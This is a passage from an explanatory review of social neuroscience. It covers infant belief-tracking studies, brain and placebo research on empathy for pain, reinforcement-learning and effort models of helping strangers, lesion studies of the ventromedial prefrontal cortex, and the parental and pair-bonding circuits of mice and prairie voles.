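Baillargeon and others think that infants already understand beliefs and that spoken tasks hide this because they demand a lot of memory, language and self-control. Their best evidence is that infants have seemed to succeed in a variety of situations, including the one with the penguins, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the results have replicated.

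Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that humans have two systems. One develops early and works quickly by recording which object an agent has encountered and where, which is enough to predict where a mistaken person will search. The other develops later, takes effort and represents beliefs as such. The early system should fail when someone is mistaken about what an object is, because it doesn't represent how the object seems to that person. The penguin experiment is evidence against this limit. Jason Low and Joseph Watts (2013) found evidence for the limit in children's and adults' eye movements, but others have had trouble replicating their study.

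Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues (2020) found that three- and four-year-olds' success on spoken tasks was related to the structure of the precuneus and TPJ, while their success on a looking task was related to the structure of a neighbouring region. This fits the idea that children use two systems, but the evidence relies on the same kind of looking measure that has often failed to replicate.

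Perner, Ruffman and others think behaviour rules could explain the positive results. Alternatively, infants and apes may track only what others know or don't know. The table shows what each account predicts for three tests.

| Account | Where should a mistaken agent search, out of several places? | Does the viewer's own experience with a blindfold matter? | Can the viewer predict mistakes about identity? |
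|---|---|---|---|
| Early full competence | The place the agent believes in | Yes | Yes |
| Two systems | The place the agent believes in | Probably | Not with the early system |
| Rules about visible behaviour | The place the agent last looked | No | No |
| Knowledge and ignorance only | No particular place | Yes | No |

The first test needs more than two places, because with two, someone who assumes that ignorant people choose the wrong one will make the same prediction as someone who tracks a false belief. Adults in ManyBabies 2 seem to have assumed this, since they looked more at the wrong exit when the bear didn't know which exit was right. With four boxes, only someone who tracks the false belief can predict which wrong box a person will choose.

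Some researchers think that the measures are too noisy to show which of these four accounts is right, and this is currently the best-supported position on infants. In 2018, Sebastian Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Ulf Liszkowski gave two-year-olds four nonverbal tests, and children who did well on one did not reliably do well on the others. Before any of the three tests could change this position, researchers would need a measure that works when beliefs don't matter, gives the same result in several laboratories and agrees with at least one other measure in the same children. ManyBabies 2 has begun a follow-up that measures responses after the agent acts, including changes in pupil size, because predicting an action may be harder for toddlers than noticing that it was odd.

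## Do we share the pain we see in others?

Many people wince when they see someone trap a finger, so understanding someone's pain may be less detached than understanding a false belief. After the discovery of mirror neurons, researchers extended the Parma group's idea from actions to feelings. They proposed that people understand another person's pain by activating the brain systems that produce their own. On this view, nobody could understand another person's pain without feeling some of it. Most tests of the idea have used pain, which researchers can produce on demand and adjust in strength.

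### The couples experiment

*Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004), by Tania Singer and colleagues, reports the best-known test, for which they invited 16 couples to their laboratory. According to HealthDay's *Empathy not just an idea*, the woman lay in a scanner while her partner sat beside it. Both had electrodes on their right hands that gave brief painful or painless stimulation, and the woman knew from a signal when her partner was in pain.

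The anterior (front) part of the insula and the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a midline region of the frontal lobe, responded both to the woman's own pain and to the signal about her partner's. So did the brainstem and cerebellum. The cortex for bodily sensation and movement responded only to her own pain, as did the posterior insula and a part of the ACC further back. Singer's team concluded that people share how unpleasant another's pain is but not its sensory qualities, such as where it is and whether it burns or stabs. Women with higher empathy scores also showed more activity in the anterior insula and ACC, although 16 people are too few for this correlation to be strong evidence.

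Claus Lamm, Jean Decety and Singer pooled later studies in a 2011 meta-analysis and again found activity in the anterior insula and a neighbouring part of the cingulate cortex. According to Kanske's *The social mind* (2018), the two usual methods produce different results. Pictures of someone being hurt activated these regions, while abstract signals, like the one in the couples experiment, also activated the mentalizing network, presumably because people had to work out what the signal meant for the other person. Pictures are also more likely than signals to activate the cortex for bodily sensation. The conclusion that people share none of the sensory side of pain may therefore be partly the result of using a method in which participants saw no injury.

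### What overlap in a scan leaves open

One voxel pools the activity of millions of neurons. If half of them responded only to a woman's own pain and the other half only to her partner's, the voxel would respond to both, even though no single cell did. The scan would look the same as if every cell were a mirror neuron for pain.

Inferring shared pain from activity in the anterior insula and ACC is also a weak reverse inference, because these regions can be active without pain. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo et al., 2016) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 imaging studies in which both were among the regions most often active across all kinds of tasks. Parts of the ACC that usually respond to pain can even be active in people born unable to feel it.

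### Separate patterns for felt and seen pain

Researchers can get more from a scan by looking at the pattern of activity across voxels, as Ashar's team did for care and distress. The response of a pain marker is

R = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ,

where a is the activity in a voxel and w is its weight. Take a hypothetical region of two voxels with weights of 1 and −1. Felt pain raises their activity by 3 and 1, and seen pain raises it by 1 and 3. The average rise is 2 in both cases, so an ordinary analysis finds perfect overlap, but the marker gives 2 for felt pain and −2 for seen pain.

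Krishnan and colleagues applied this method to 28 people. In one part of the experiment, the participants felt heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on the forearm or foot. In the other, they saw pictures of injured hands and feet and imagined the injuries happening to themselves. They rated the pain each time. The team used an existing marker for felt pain and trained a new one on the picture ratings.

| Marker | Telling high from low felt pain | Telling high from low seen pain |
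|---|---|---|
| Felt pain | 100% | 32% |
| Seen pain | 64% | 100% |

Neither 32% nor 64% differed reliably from the 50% expected from guessing. The felt-pain marker relied mostly on the insula, the ACC and the cortex that processes bodily sensation. The seen-pain marker relied on the amygdala and parts of the mentalizing network, including the TPJ. Even within the anterior insula and ACC, where the usual analysis showed overlap, the weights of the two markers were negatively correlated.

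This is strong evidence against the idea that seeing an injury reproduces the brain pattern of being injured, but weaker evidence that the two share nothing. The 64% is 18 out of 28 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest overlap. Krishnan and colleagues also acknowledge that they trained each marker to predict one kind of pain, which isn't the most sensitive way to find something common to both. Asking people to imagine an injury may itself have engaged the mentalizing network.

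### Evidence for a common pattern

*Cross-modal representations of first-hand and vicarious pain, disgust and fairness* (Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Tusche, Singer and colleagues, 2016) did report common patterns of brain activity. Nineteen women received painful shocks or disgusting tastes, watched a friend receive them, and responded to unfair offers of money. The researchers trained a program to tell a woman's own pain from a harmless shock using her brain activity, then tested it on her response to her friend's pain. The program did better than chance with activity from the left anterior insula and the cingulate cortex.

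But it also did better than chance on the friend's disgust, and patterns for pain and disgust in the same regions resembled those for unfair offers. The women therefore seem to have shared their friends' unpleasant feelings, or perhaps just a sense that the event was important, rather than pain in particular. The right anterior insula had more specific patterns and showed little sign of sharing. An earlier study had found common patterns for felt and seen pain on the right, so the location of the effect isn't settled either.

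Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, trained a marker on brain responses to pictures of injured limbs and of faces in pain. According to Li, Racey and colleagues (2024), in *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain*, this marker could also distinguish levels of heat that people felt on their own skin. Li's team then took the felt-pain marker that Krishnan's group had used and applied it to three sets of scans of people looking at painful and harmless pictures. It distinguished the two kinds of picture in two of the sets.

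The positive results came largely from people who say that they feel pain in their own bodies when they see someone else hurt, a group that makes up to a quarter of the population. In the newest of the three sets, the marker worked only for some of these people. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with electric shocks, found that their brain activity distinguished self from other less well than other people's did. It also found some common patterns in the cingulate cortex and right insula. However, the program trained on the other person's pain could not recognise that pain in new trials, so its success with felt pain is hard to interpret.

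Some of the disagreement may come from the teams giving their programs different tasks. Krishnan's group used only painful pictures and tested whether a marker could grade them, while most of the opposing studies compared painful pictures or events with harmless ones. A general signal that something bad is happening could distinguish a trapped finger from a safe one but be too crude to distinguish a bad injury from a worse one.

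### Painkillers that aren't painkillers

If empathy for pain uses the same system as pain, changing a person's own pain should change their empathy. Markus Rütgen, Lamm and colleagues tested this in Vienna in 2015 by giving people a pill with no active ingredient and telling them it was a strong painkiller. The participants rated their own electric shocks as less painful. They also rated the shocks another person seemed to receive as less painful, and found watching them less unpleasant. Placebo pain relief depends partly on the body's own opioids. When the team also gave people naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, the placebo's effects on both pain and empathy shrank or disappeared.

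This is better evidence than overlap in a scan, because the researchers reduced the participants' own pain and found that their empathy for pain fell too. But the participants believed they had taken a painkiller and knew that the other person had not. Someone who has just found a shock mild may simply judge that it is mild for others too. Dominik Mischkowski's group reported in 2016 that paracetamol, a real painkiller, also reduced empathy for pain, though people may have expectations about real pills as well.

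Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to remove the influence of expectations. They gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and an inactive pill in another, and described both as agents that improve the scanner's signal. Since naltrexone blocks the body's own pain relief, the researchers predicted that it would increase both pain and empathy. Instead, people on naltrexone rated their own shocks as less painful (an effect of 0.43 standard deviations) and found the other person's shocks less unpleasant (0.36). Their estimates of how much pain the other person felt did not change reliably (0.21), nor did the time they could keep a hand in cold water.

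The study's prediction failed, so Braunstein and colleagues are being generous when they take the matching changes as support for a shared opioid mechanism. The effects were no larger than the smallest the study could reliably detect, and a fault made the brain scans unusable. Naltrexone might also have dulled unpleasant feelings in general. The unchanged estimates of the other person's pain don't rule this out, because they were judgements rather than feelings. To test it, the study would have needed to include something unpleasant but painless, such as a bad smell.

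The placebo studies also come from one laboratory, and Braunstein and colleagues say the findings have not yet been independently replicated. Results with pictures have been mixed. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* reports that a placebo reduced activity in the posterior insula, which in the couples experiment had responded only to a woman's own pain. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) reports no reduction specific to bodily sensation.

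### Pain neurons in rats

Only recordings from single cells can show whether the same neurons respond to felt and seen pain. In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) placed electrodes in the ACC of 17 rats. Each rat watched another rat receive foot shocks, felt a painful heat laser on its own paws or tail, and heard a tone it had learned to fear. Comparing the laser with the tone let the researchers separate pain from other kinds of alarm.

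Of the 84 cells the researchers could follow throughout, 59 responded to the other rat's shocks. Of these, 25 also responded to the laser but not the tone, 11 to the tone but not the laser, and 3 to both. Cells of different kinds were mixed together, which could explain why the ACC looks so unselective in human scans, whose voxels are much larger than cells. A program trained to estimate the strength of the other rat's shocks from these cells could also estimate the strength of the laser without further training. A program trained on the laser could not do the same for the shocks unless the researchers restricted it to cells that responded to both the laser and the shocks. So the rat ACC contains a shared code for felt and observed pain, but many of its pain cells are not part of that code.

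The team then injected the ACC of six other rats with a drug that temporarily silences neurons. These rats froze much less than untreated ones while watching another rat receive shocks, but the drug didn't reduce their freezing at the tone. The ACC therefore helps produce the reaction to another rat's shocks, although the drug silenced the whole area and not just the mirror cells.

The observer rats probably weren't copying movements. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* points out that observers don't jump when the shocked rat jumps, and that the two animals freeze to a similar extent but not at the same moments. The observers' reaction looks like emotional contagion. Carrillo and colleagues don't call it empathy, because nothing shows that the observer knew whose distress it was. Rats react strongly only if they have been shocked themselves. The team suspects that a rat learns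 to link squealing with pain by hearing its own squeals, which is similar to Heyes's account of how mirror neurons for action arise. A rat that has been shocked before may freeze because it expects to be shocked again.

### Human recordings and people who feel no pain

Such evidence is scarce in humans. Carrillo and colleagues mention one report of a single neuron in a patient's ACC that responded to both felt and observed pain. In 2022 Efe Soyman and colleagues published recordings from inside the insula of seven people with epilepsy, who watched short films of someone in pain and rated how much it hurt. Insula activity rose with the ratings. This confirms that the insula carries information about the intensity of other people's pain, but the study measured only responses to others' pain, so it can't show that the same cells respond to the patients' own.

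Studies of people born unable to feel pain help test whether understanding someone else's pain requires re-creating it. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues reported in 2006 that 12 such people could judge pain from facial expressions about as well as anyone else, and knew which injuries are supposed to hurt. They did worse when they saw an accident without any sign of how the victim reacted. Li and colleagues summarise this research as showing that such patients greatly underestimate others' pain when emotional cues are missing. Having felt pain seems to help people judge what an injury is like, but people who have never felt it can still learn that someone is suffering.

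### What people share, and whether they help

Evidence suggests that seeing someone hurt activates part of the brain system that makes a person's own pain unpleasant. The stronger claim, that people feel another's pain by using their own pain system, has not held up. In humans, the part that is activated also appears to process other unpleasant events, though in rats some of it is more specific to pain. This shared unpleasantness affects how bad it feels to watch someone suffer much more than it affects judgments of how much they are suffering.

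Feeling bad at the sight of pain can lead someone to help. A 2022 study by Helena Hartmann and colleagues found that a placebo painkiller made people less willing to make a sacrifice to reduce another person's pain. Kanske describes work by Anita Tusche and colleagues in which activity in the anterior insula and the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) predicted how much people would give up to help someone in need.

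But sharing another's pain is only loosely linked to helping them. The response is weaker when the sufferer belongs to another group, and Singer notes that personal distress often leads people to withdraw. Sharing can even interfere with understanding. In the EmpaToM task, when a film was distressing, activity in the anterior insula inhibited activity in the TPJ, and people got worse at working out what the speaker was thinking. A rat's freezing does not help its neighbour either, and Carrillo and colleagues did not test whether silencing the ACC would make a rat less willing to help another.

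## How does the brain value what happens to someone else?

People who share a stranger's pain don't always help. Helping also depends on how much they value the stranger's welfare compared with their own money, time and comfort. To study this, neuroscientists have tested whether a simple theory of how animals learn what is good for themselves also describes how people learn what is good for someone else.

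### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a person or animal keeps an estimate of how rewarding each option is and corrects it after every outcome:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value).

The part in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error goes into the new estimate. Suppose a woman values a button at 0.5, presses it and gets a reward of 1, so the error is 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.3, her new estimate is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. At 0.2, it is 0.6. If she learns at 0.3 when she presses for herself and at 0.2 when she presses for a stranger, the same outcome changes her estimate less when the stranger gets the reward.

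A higher learning rate isn't always better. If the next press brings no reward, the faster learner's value for the button drops from 0.65 to 0.455, while the slower learner's drops only from 0.6 to 0.48. When pressing a button is rewarded three times in four, a slower learner is less likely to abandon it after one unlucky press.

The equation became popular in neuroscience because it matched recordings from the brain. *Social learning through prediction error in the brain* (Joiner, Piva and colleagues, 2017) explains that dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrain signal the prediction error for an animal's own reward.

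### Learning for a stranger

Lockwood, Apps and colleagues (2016), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy*, applied the equation to rewards for other people. Participants in a scanner chose between symbols and had to learn by trial and error how likely each was to pay out. The rewards went to the participant in some rounds, to another person in others, and to no one in the rest. The rounds that rewarded no one show how well people learn when nobody gains.

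People learned to win rewards for the other person, but more slowly than for themselves. To find the related brain activity, the researchers fitted the learning model to people's choices, used it to calculate the prediction error on each trial, and looked for regions whose activity rose and fell with that error. This is stronger evidence than a region being active during a task, because the activity has to follow the error from trial to trial. Activity in the subgenual ACC, the part beneath the front bend of the fibres joining the two halves of the brain, tracked the error only when the other person stood to gain. People who rated themselves as more empathic learned faster for the other person, and their subgenual ACC responded more selectively to the other person's rewards.

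The link with empathy looks less simple in a later study of 74 people aged 9 to 21. *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning* reports that those with higher cognitive empathy scores did better when learning for others (a correlation of .30) but had lower learning rates (−.26). These results are compatible because a lower rate can be an advantage when the symbols are unreliable. A high learning rate is therefore not in itself a sign of concern for others. Both studies relied on self-rated empathy.

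### Three signals about another person

Researchers often describe different brain signals as responses to "others' rewards". Suppose Daniel watches a colleague choose one of two scratch cards. He expects her to take the blue one, but she takes the red one. The difference is an error in predicting her choice, which he can use to predict her better next time. He gave the red card an even chance of winning, and it wins. This is an error in predicting her reward, and he can use it to learn about the cards. He may also feel pleasure at her win, which is called vicarious reward.

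Daniel could make and correct both errors even if he disliked her, because a rival has good reason to learn what she will choose and win. *Functions of primate amygdala neurons in economic decisions and social decision simulation* describes neurons in the monkey ACC that predict a partner's choices during competition. Only Daniel's pleasure suggests that her gain matters to him, and even then he might be hoping that she will share it.

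A brain region can carry one of these signals without another. Joiner and colleagues describe recordings from the striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain that receives much of the midbrain's dopamine. Neurons there signalled a monkey's own rewards and another monkey's actions, but not the other monkey's rewards. In rats, dopamine release in the lower part of the striatum rose more when another rat received a reward than when the reward went to an empty box, though the rise was much smaller than for the rat's own reward. The rise could be vicarious reward, but a rat that sees another rat fed may also expect to be fed itself.

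The signal Lockwood found in the subgenual ACC is a prediction error about another person's reward. It shows that the brain tracks how well someone else is doing, but it doesn't show that people enjoyed the stranger's winnings.

### Monkeys that give away juice

In *Neuronal reference frames for social decisions in primate frontal cortex*, Chang, Gariépy and Platt (2012) recorded from single neurons while a monkey decided whether juice would go to himself, a second monkey or neither. They compared three areas: the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe, and two parts of the anterior cingulate cortex, the sulcus (a groove) and the gyrus (the ridge beside it).

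| Area | When most cells signalled a reward outcome |
|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex | The monkey himself got the juice |
| ACC sulcus | The other monkey or neither monkey got it |
| ACC gyrus | The other monkey got it, the monkey himself got it, or either did, depending on the cell |

The result for the ACC sulcus shows why the "neither" option matters. If the monkeys had chosen only between themselves and a partner, these cells would have seemed to respond to the partner's juice. But they also responded when nobody got any, so they probably signalled that the monkey himself had got none. Researchers who compare only "self" with "other" in an imaging study could make the same mistake about a whole region.

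Some cells in the ACC gyrus signalled the partner's reward specifically, and others responded to both monkeys' rewards. A scan can't easily separate the two types because each voxel pools many cells, so the recordings are the best evidence that some neurons represent another animal's reward as distinct from one's own, while others don't distinguish between them. The recordings don't show what the monkey does with this information.

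Basile, Schafroth and colleagues (2020), in *The anterior cingulate cortex is necessary for forming prosocial preferences*, tested monkeys on a similar task before and after removing the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC). Before surgery, the monkeys had learned which pictures led to juice for themselves, for a partner or for neither. According to a commentary by Lockwood, O'Nell and Apps (2020), *Anterior cingulate cortex*, the monkeys without an ACC kept up the prosocial choices they had already learned, but could no longer learn which new actions rewarded the partner. The ACC therefore seems necessary for learning how to benefit another monkey.

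This has two possible explanations. The monkeys may have stopped finding a partner's juice rewarding and kept choosing the old pictures out of habit. Or they may still have found it rewarding but been unable to connect new pictures with who got the juice. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates*, a later review, describes the question as open.

### What effort for others costs

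Helping usually takes work as well as knowledge. In a task that Patricia Lockwood's group developed, people choose between resting for one credit and squeezing a handle for more credits, which are worth money. The harder offers require up to 70% of a person's maximum grip strength. A simple formula describes the choices well:

value = reward − k × effort².

k measures how steeply effort reduces the value of a reward. With a reward of 8 and an effort of 4, a k of 0.2 gives a value of 8 − 0.2 × 4² = 4.8, and a k of 0.4 gives 8 − 0.4 × 4² = 1.6. Because effort is squared, a difference in k has little effect on easy tasks and a large effect on hard ones.

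In *Distinct neural representations for prosocial and self-benefiting effort* (Lockwood, Wittmann and colleagues, 2022), people accepted 79% of offers to work for themselves and 54% of offers to work for an anonymous stranger. The estimated median k, which measures how steeply effort reduces a reward's value, was 0.07 for themselves and 0.15 for the stranger. People also squeezed less hard for the stranger, although they reached the required level just as often (97% of the time). In the ACC gyrus, activity patterns varied with the required effort only when the stranger would benefit, and this effect was stronger in people who reported more affective empathy.

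A higher k for a stranger could mean that squeezing feels harder when it is for someone else, or that people value the stranger's reward less. Suppose squeezing feels equally hard either way, but people value a stranger's credit at only a fraction w of their own. The offer is then worth w × reward − c × effort², where c is how strongly effort lowers the offer's value. Dividing by w gives reward − (c/w) × effort², so the researcher would find a k of c/w. If w were a little under a half, k would rise from 0.07 to 0.15. The 2022 team tried models with a separate weight on reward, but these fitted worse and the team couldn't estimate them reliably. The higher k therefore shows that people are less willing to work for strangers, but it doesn't establish the reason.

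The gap has replicated well when the reward is money. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* found it when people clicked boxes on a screen instead of squeezing a handle. A 2026 study, *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, found it again. It also found that after making an effort, people responded more strongly to a large reward for themselves but less strongly to one for someone else. Participants found the task no more difficult when they worked for others, but disliked it more as the required effort rose. This suggests that the difference comes from how people feel about the work, not from how demanding they think it is.

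### Working to spare someone pain

These results come from experiments with small sums of money, so they may not mean that people are always half-hearted about strangers. *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior* (Massaccesi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the money with electric shocks. Fifty people could rest and let six painful shocks go ahead, or squeeze a handle to reduce the number to between one and five. In half the trials the shocks were for the participant, and in the other half they were for another person, who was actually working with the researchers and never received any.

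Participants were about as willing to work for the other person as for themselves, and squeezed about as hard. Estimates of k also showed little difference. The team had earlier found that people learn better to avoid shocks for a stranger than for themselves, the reverse of the usual result with money.

People may care more about a stranger's pain than about a stranger's income, which would be reasonable when the income is a few pounds. But the participants were also deciding whether someone else would be hurt, so they may have worked to avoid guilt or the discomfort of knowing about the shocks. The experiment can't distinguish these motives from compassion, because participants had no easy way to avoid both doing the work and learning the outcome.

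### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Scans can't show whether people need a region in order to work or learn for others. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which covers the lower part of the frontal lobe's inner surface and some of its underside, includes the subgenual ACC. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) gave the effort task to 25 patients with damage there, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people.

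The patients with ventromedial damage worked about as willingly for themselves as the other groups did, but less willingly for a stranger. Their k for the stranger was about twice that of the patients with damage elsewhere. When they did choose to work for the stranger, they reached the required force 87% of the time, compared with 95% when working for themselves. General apathy or a weak grip can't explain this, because either would also have reduced what they earned for themselves.

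Willingness to help also depended on where in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex the damage was. Patients with damage on the inner surface, including the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, were less willing to help. Those with damage further to the side were more willing to help than the other ventromedial patients. These findings come from a small number of patients with overlapping injuries, so the boundaries between the areas are uncertain.

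In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (2025), Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues gave the learning task to 28 patients with ventromedial damage, 21 with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. One symbol in each pair paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. When learning for another person, the ventromedial patients chose the better symbol 57% of the time, which wasn't reliably above chance. They did better when no one benefited. The healthy group was equally accurate whether another person or no one benefited. Damage to the subgenual ACC was associated with slower learning from good outcomes for the other person, and the area overlapped with the one that tracked errors in the 2016 study. These results support the earlier brain-scan findings with a different method, although Lockwood was involved in both studies.

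The patients learned less well for the other person than for no one. Indifference doesn't fully explain this, because patients who simply didn't care about the other person would have learned equally well in both cases. They also no longer learned better for themselves than for no one, as people usually do, so the damage affected more than concern for others. The two patient studies aren't independent, because both recruited from the same database of 453 patients and probably tested many of the same people.

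Gueguen and colleagues also found no significant difference in self-reported empathy between the patients with ventromedial damage and the other groups. People with this damage may therefore put less effort into helping a stranger even if they consider themselves as empathic as anyone else.

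## Where does the motive to care for others come from?

Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex work less for strangers than other people do, but this doesn't explain why people care about strangers at all. Evolution easily explains care for offspring, because parents who feed and protect their young leave more descendants, but care for other adults is harder to explain. One old hypothesis is that it grew out of parenting, and that an animal comforting a companion uses brain circuits that evolved for looking after its young.

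### The parental circuit in mice

Animal parents are motivated to give care by signals from a small, distressed animal of their own species, not by the evolutionary benefit of parenting. Kuroda, Fukumitsu and colleagues, in *Parental Brain Through Time*, point out that these parents don't intend to spread their genes and don't recognise their relatives precisely. As a result, they often look after young that aren't theirs, sometimes even young of another species.

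A mouse pup outside the nest gives off smells and makes ultrasonic calls. According to *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior*, an adult responds by carrying the pup back to the nest in its mouth. The adult may then lick the pup and crouch over it. Researchers often measure this retrieval because it is easy to recognise and fathers and non-parents do it too.

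The medial preoptic area (MPOA), part of the hypothalamus, controls parental care. Michael Numan found in the 1970s that rat mothers with damage there stopped caring for their pups. Kuroda and colleagues later destroyed only the central part of the MPOA in mice. Both males and females stopped retrieving pups and began to attack them. They still ate and moved normally, and females could still mate and give birth, so general illness can't explain the change. The MPOA also matters for parental care in hamsters, rabbits and sheep. *A calcitonin receptor-expressing subregion of the medial preoptic area* (Shinozuka, Yano-Nashimoto and colleagues, 2022) linked part of it to how well marmosets, which are small monkeys, tolerate infants in their care.

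Virgin male mice often kill pups instead of caring for them, but Akst notes in *The Infanticidal-to-Paternal Switch* that males that mated three weeks earlier usually don't kill them. A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, so the change presumably protects a male's own young.

In 2014, Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues looked for the cells behind these opposite responses and found MPOA neurons that produce galanin, a small signalling molecule, and are often active after maternal behaviour. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* reports that killing these neurons severely impaired parenting in both sexes, while activating them with light stopped virgin males from attacking pups. *Neural Contributions of the Hypothalamus to Parental Behaviour* adds that virgin females began to attack pups after losing these neurons, but sexually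 experienced animals did not.

Circumstances can also change how a male responds to pups. Popular Science describes a 2026 study of African striped mice, whose males range from attentive to violent. Males with more MPOA activity around pups were more caring. Males living in groups had higher activity of a gene called *Agouti* in the MPOA, and artificially raising that gene's activity made caring males indifferent or hostile. Some males became interested in pups again after researchers moved them from groups to solitary housing.

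### Reaching a pup and caring for it

Kohl, Babayan and colleagues in Dulac's group found that the galanin neurons form largely separate pools that send signals to different parts of the brain (*Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, 2018). The team used light to activate or silence three of these connections.

| Where the neurons send signals | Effect of activating the connection | Effect of silencing it in virgin females |
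|---|---|---|
| Periaqueductal grey, a midbrain area that helps control movement | More pup grooming, and fewer attacks by virgin males | Less pup grooming |
| Ventral tegmental area, the source of much of the brain's dopamine | More climbing over a barrier to reach pups | Less climbing |
| Medial amygdala, which processes social scents | Less fighting between males, and no change in pup care | No clear effect |

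Activating the connection to the ventral tegmental area made virgin males climb the barrier more often, but they still attacked the pups on the other side. Wanting to reach a pup therefore differs from wanting to look after it. The evidence that this connection supplies motivation also comes mostly from artificial stimulation, because the activity of these neurons did not change significantly during ordinary parenting.

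Research on another group of MPOA cells suggests how the area could affect dopamine. Kuroda and colleagues describe neurons that respond to oestrogen and become more active as a female approaches a pup. These neurons mainly inhibit cells in the ventral tegmental area that don't produce dopamine. Since such cells can inhibit dopamine neurons, suppressing them could increase dopamine release. Dopamine neurons do become active when the female begins to retrieve the pup, although Kuroda and colleagues suspect that they signal a reward prediction error rather than the retrieval itself.

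Hormones can adjust the circuit. *A prolactin-receptive neural circuit drives maternal interactions with pups in mice* (2026) identifies a prolactin-responsive connection from the medial preoptic area (MPOA) to the ventral tegmental area. Prolactin also promotes milk production.

### The human parental brain

Much less is known about the circuit in people. Kuroda and colleagues cite only supportive observations for the human MPOA. The area is a few millimetres across, about one or two voxels in an ordinary brain scan, and researchers can't silence its cells in healthy parents.

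Brain scans show larger networks that respond to a parent's own child. In 2014, Eyal Abraham, Ruth Feldman and colleagues compared mothers who were the main caregiver, fathers who helped them, and gay fathers raising a child without a mother. Mothers showed more activity in the amygdala when they watched films of themselves with their babies, while the helping fathers showed more in the superior temporal sulcus, part of the mentalizing network. The gay fathers showed high activity in both. This suggests that people can develop a strong parental response without having been pregnant, although the groups also differed in other ways.

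Pregnancy may change some of the same regions. Elseline Hoekzema and colleagues scanned 25 women before and after their first pregnancy and reported in 2017 that the women had lost grey matter in areas that overlap with the mentalizing network. Women with larger losses reported stronger attachment to their babies. The loss could mean that the tissue became more specialised, but the scans can't show this. Human parents probably use regions for understanding minds as well as regions for motivation, since a parent has to work out why a baby is crying.

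### How prairie voles choose a partner

Unlike most mammals, prairie voles form lasting bonds with a mate. This makes them useful for studying attachment, a lasting tie to a particular individual.

In the partner-preference test, a vole first lives with an animal of the opposite sex for a few hours to several days. Researchers then tether this partner and an unfamiliar vole in separate parts of an enclosure and let the first vole move freely, usually for three hours. If it spends much more time huddling with its partner than with the stranger, researchers conclude that it has formed a preference. Bonded voles also tend to attack strangers.

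Early drug experiments suggested that oxytocin and vasopressin, two similar hormones that also carry signals in the brain, help voles bond with a partner. *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles* (Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues, 2025) summarises this work. Giving voles either hormone produced a partner preference without mating, and blocking its receptors disrupted bonding. In 2004, Miranda Lim and colleagues added vasopressin receptors to the forebrains of male meadow voles, which don't normally bond, and the males then preferred their partners.

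Dopamine seems to help male prairie voles form a first bond and then to help prevent a second one. Brandon Aragona, Zuoxin Wang and colleagues reported in 2006 that activating the D2 family of dopamine receptors in the males' nucleus accumbens helped a bond to form, while activating the D1 family prevented it. After about two weeks with a partner, males had more D1 receptors there, and blocking these made them less aggressive towards unfamiliar females.

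### Voles without the oxytocin receptor

Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, found that voles born without the receptor still bonded, although the drug studies had led many researchers to expect they wouldn't. They used gene editing to create three lines of these voles. After a week with a partner, males and females in all three lines preferred that partner to a stranger. In the two lines tested as parents, both sexes cared for their pups about as much as normal voles did. Pups of mothers without the receptor were lighter at weaning and fewer survived, probably because their mothers released less milk. It was still a surprise that any survived, because mouse mothers without the receptor lose all their pups within a day.

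Sharma and colleagues found that voles without the receptor took longer to prefer their partner, a difference that is hidden if the voles are tested after a week together. Normal females preferred their partner after 6 hours together and normal males after 5 days, but voles without the receptor did not. The difference disappeared after a full day for females and 7 days for males. Even then, females without the receptor were friendlier than normal females to an unfamiliar male when their partner was away. The journal's assessment called the evidence solid but said that larger samples would help.

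The oxytocin receptor also affects friendships. The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships* describes a study in which Annaliese Beery's team housed voles with a companion of the same sex. Voles without the receptor made friends more slowly and lost interest in their original companion when new voles arrived. They still wanted company but were less selective, pressing a lever about equally often to reach a friend or a stranger.

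Blocking a receptor in adults can have different effects from deleting it before birth. An adult brain may depend on a receptor it developed with, but a brain that develops without it may come to rely on other signals. For example, oxytocin can also act on vasopressin receptors, so losing its own receptor may not remove all its effects. Berendzen and colleagues found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin, but they couldn't rule out subtler compensation. Deletion can also disturb development, so a behavioural change doesn't prove that adults need the receptor at the time of the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues did find changes in gene activity in several brain regions after deletion.

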